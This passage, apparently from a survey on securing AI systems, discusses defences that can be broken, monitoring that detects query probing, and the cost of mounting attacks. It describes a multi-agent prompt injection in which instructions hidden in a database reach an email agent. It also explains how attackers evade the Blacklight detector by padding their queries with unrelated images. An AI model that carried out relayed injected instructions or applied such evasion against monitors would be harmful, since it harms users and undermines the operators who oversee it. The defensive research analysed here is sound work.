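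The guarantee can also fail when agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes an attacker who hides instructions in a database. One agent reads them and passes them to an email agent, whose planning model treats them as a trusted request.

A request such as "do whatever this email asks" is hard to secure even for a single agent, because the action has to come from untrusted text. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often on such tasks. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* concludes that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. An agent that only books meeting rooms is a much better candidate for such guarantees.

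### The case for defences that can be broken

Few defences survive every permitted attack, and Eykholt and colleagues argue that requiring them to do so has held back useful work. They say reviewers expect a defence to be nearly perfect but accept attacks that assume far too much. Deployed models are also part of larger systems with logins, logs and people who investigate alarms, and the usual tests leave these out.

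One of their examples is a published attack on software that detects improper access to hospital records. The attack assumes that a doctor or nurse can obtain the detection model and, in the more realistic version, knows roughly 30% of a week's record accesses, or nearly 25,000. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know roughly 140.

Known incidents also tend to involve simpler methods. Eykholt and colleagues cite a study of real phishing pages, which found that people had evaded a detector with blurring, cropping and misspellings rather than any published attack. This is a good reason to study ordinary tricks, but few real attackers have to keep their changes small. In another example from Gilmer and colleagues, someone who posts abusive images of another person only needs the victim to be recognisable. Real attackers may therefore know less than the ones in research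 papers but have more freedom to alter their inputs.

Eykholt and colleagues argue that attackers usually have to probe a model before they can fool it, and that this probing is easy to detect. They tested this with Blacklight, a detector that raises an alarm when someone submits several nearly identical images. Against an adversarially trained model with no detector, the black-box Square Attack succeeded in all 100 trials, using about 72 queries on average. When Blacklight stored the last 50 images, the attack succeeded before being caught in only 13.

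One obvious way to evade Blacklight is to submit unrelated pictures between the suspicious ones until the earlier suspicious ones drop out of its memory. With 35 rounds of unrelated pictures the attack succeeded in only 23 trials, but with longer gaps it almost always succeeded. Eykholt and colleagues reply that the attacker has to pay for the extra queries and guess the length of the detector's memory, and that a wrong guess gets the attack detected.

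They report similar results for projected gradient descent, but those are less convincing because that attack needs the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can run it on their own computer, where no detector is running. In the four incidents they describe, the attackers or researchers likewise had a local copy of the model, trained an imitation of it, or fed images to an app on their own phone. Monitoring helps mostly when the attacker has none of these options.

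### When both sides can adapt

*The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker and a monitoring defence that both learn from experience. The attacker sees only the model's final label. The defence watches for queries that resemble earlier suspicious ones and answers them with the second most likely label, which misleads the attacker without revealing that anything is wrong.

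They took two existing attacks, BAGS and HSJA, and used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to adjust the attacker's or the defender's settings. The table gives attack success rates, each based on 100 trials, on a normally trained CIFAR-10 model after up to 5,000 queries.

| Attack | Defence | BAGS | HSJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 5% | 100% |
| Learning | None | 100% | 100% |
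| Standard | Fixed | 0% | 7% |
| Learning | Fixed | 93% | 85% |
| Standard | Learning | 0% | 0% |
| Learning | Trained, then fixed | 30% | 2% |
| Learning | Learning, best case for the attacker | 5% | 23% |
| Learning | Learning, best case for the defender | 0% | 1% |

The fixed defence looked excellent until the attacker began to learn. A defence that kept learning held the attacker to a 23% success rate even in the worst case tested, and lowered clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The learning attacker also beat Blacklight, succeeding 98% of the time with BAGS and 78% with HSJA. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues conclude that active defences are necessary but not sufficient against attackers of this type.

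In the same experiments, adversarial training was what the researchers call "a tax on the attacker". Without an active defence, HSJA still succeeded every time, but after 5,000 queries it needed nearly twice as large a change, 0.75 instead of 0.41. That success rate is consistent with the robust accuracy of adversarially trained models, because the researchers counted an attack as successful with a total change of up to 3, which is more than the usual per-pixel limit allows on these images.

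The results depend on the limit of 5,000 queries. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues report that attacks kept improving when they allowed more queries. They also assumed one attacker at a time, and their defence does nothing against altered images that an attacker prepared on another model.

### Putting a price on an attack

If a defence is valuable because it makes attacks more expensive, its designers have to measure that cost. Suppose each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. An attacker needs $1/p$ attempts on average, so a success costs $c/p$ on average, and attacking is profitable only if a success is worth more than that.

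At the success rates from the Gray Swan contest (0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro), an attacker paying 10 cents per attempt would spend $20 per success against the first model and about $1.20 against the second. Either cost would stop someone who hopes to earn a few cents from each of a million victims, but not someone who wants a company's payroll data.

The same calculation applies to Blacklight. The Square Attack needed about 72 queries. If the attacker hid each one among 50 unrelated pictures, the total would be about 3,600. At a tenth of a cent per query, the price of fooling the model would rise fiftyfold, from 7 cents to $3.60. Whether $3.60 deters anyone depends on what the model protects.

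The formula also assumes that attackers start afresh each time. Often they don't have to, because an attack that works on one user's assistant may work on thousands of others. For this reason, Ma and colleagues scored each injection on several different user requests. When an attack can be reused, the cost of finding it is spread over all the victims, and the defence may add almost nothing to the cost per victim. A defence raises the cost more reliably if it makes the attacker pay again for every victim, for example by requiring a new account each time.

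Automation also lowers $c$. An attack that once took a specialist several days may now take an agent a few dollars of computing, as the tests on image defences showed. Ma and colleagues' attacker worked without access to the model's weights or any training of its own, and needed only a few attempts. A cost measured against human attackers in 2024 may be much too high today, so designers should state when they measured it and which tools the attacker had.

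According to the 2018 paper on obfuscated gradients, merely slowing an attack adds no robustness, and this is true as long as attackers run the attack on their own computers. When every query goes through a monitored service, delay can be useful because the operator can block the account or change the model in the meantime. A delay of a few hours may be enough for a filter that blocks illegal streams of a boxing match, since few people will pay to watch the match the next day.

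A breakable defence is much less useful when the defender can't respond. Developers can't recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. A hospital can retrain a model that leaks its patients' records, but it can't make the leaked records private again.
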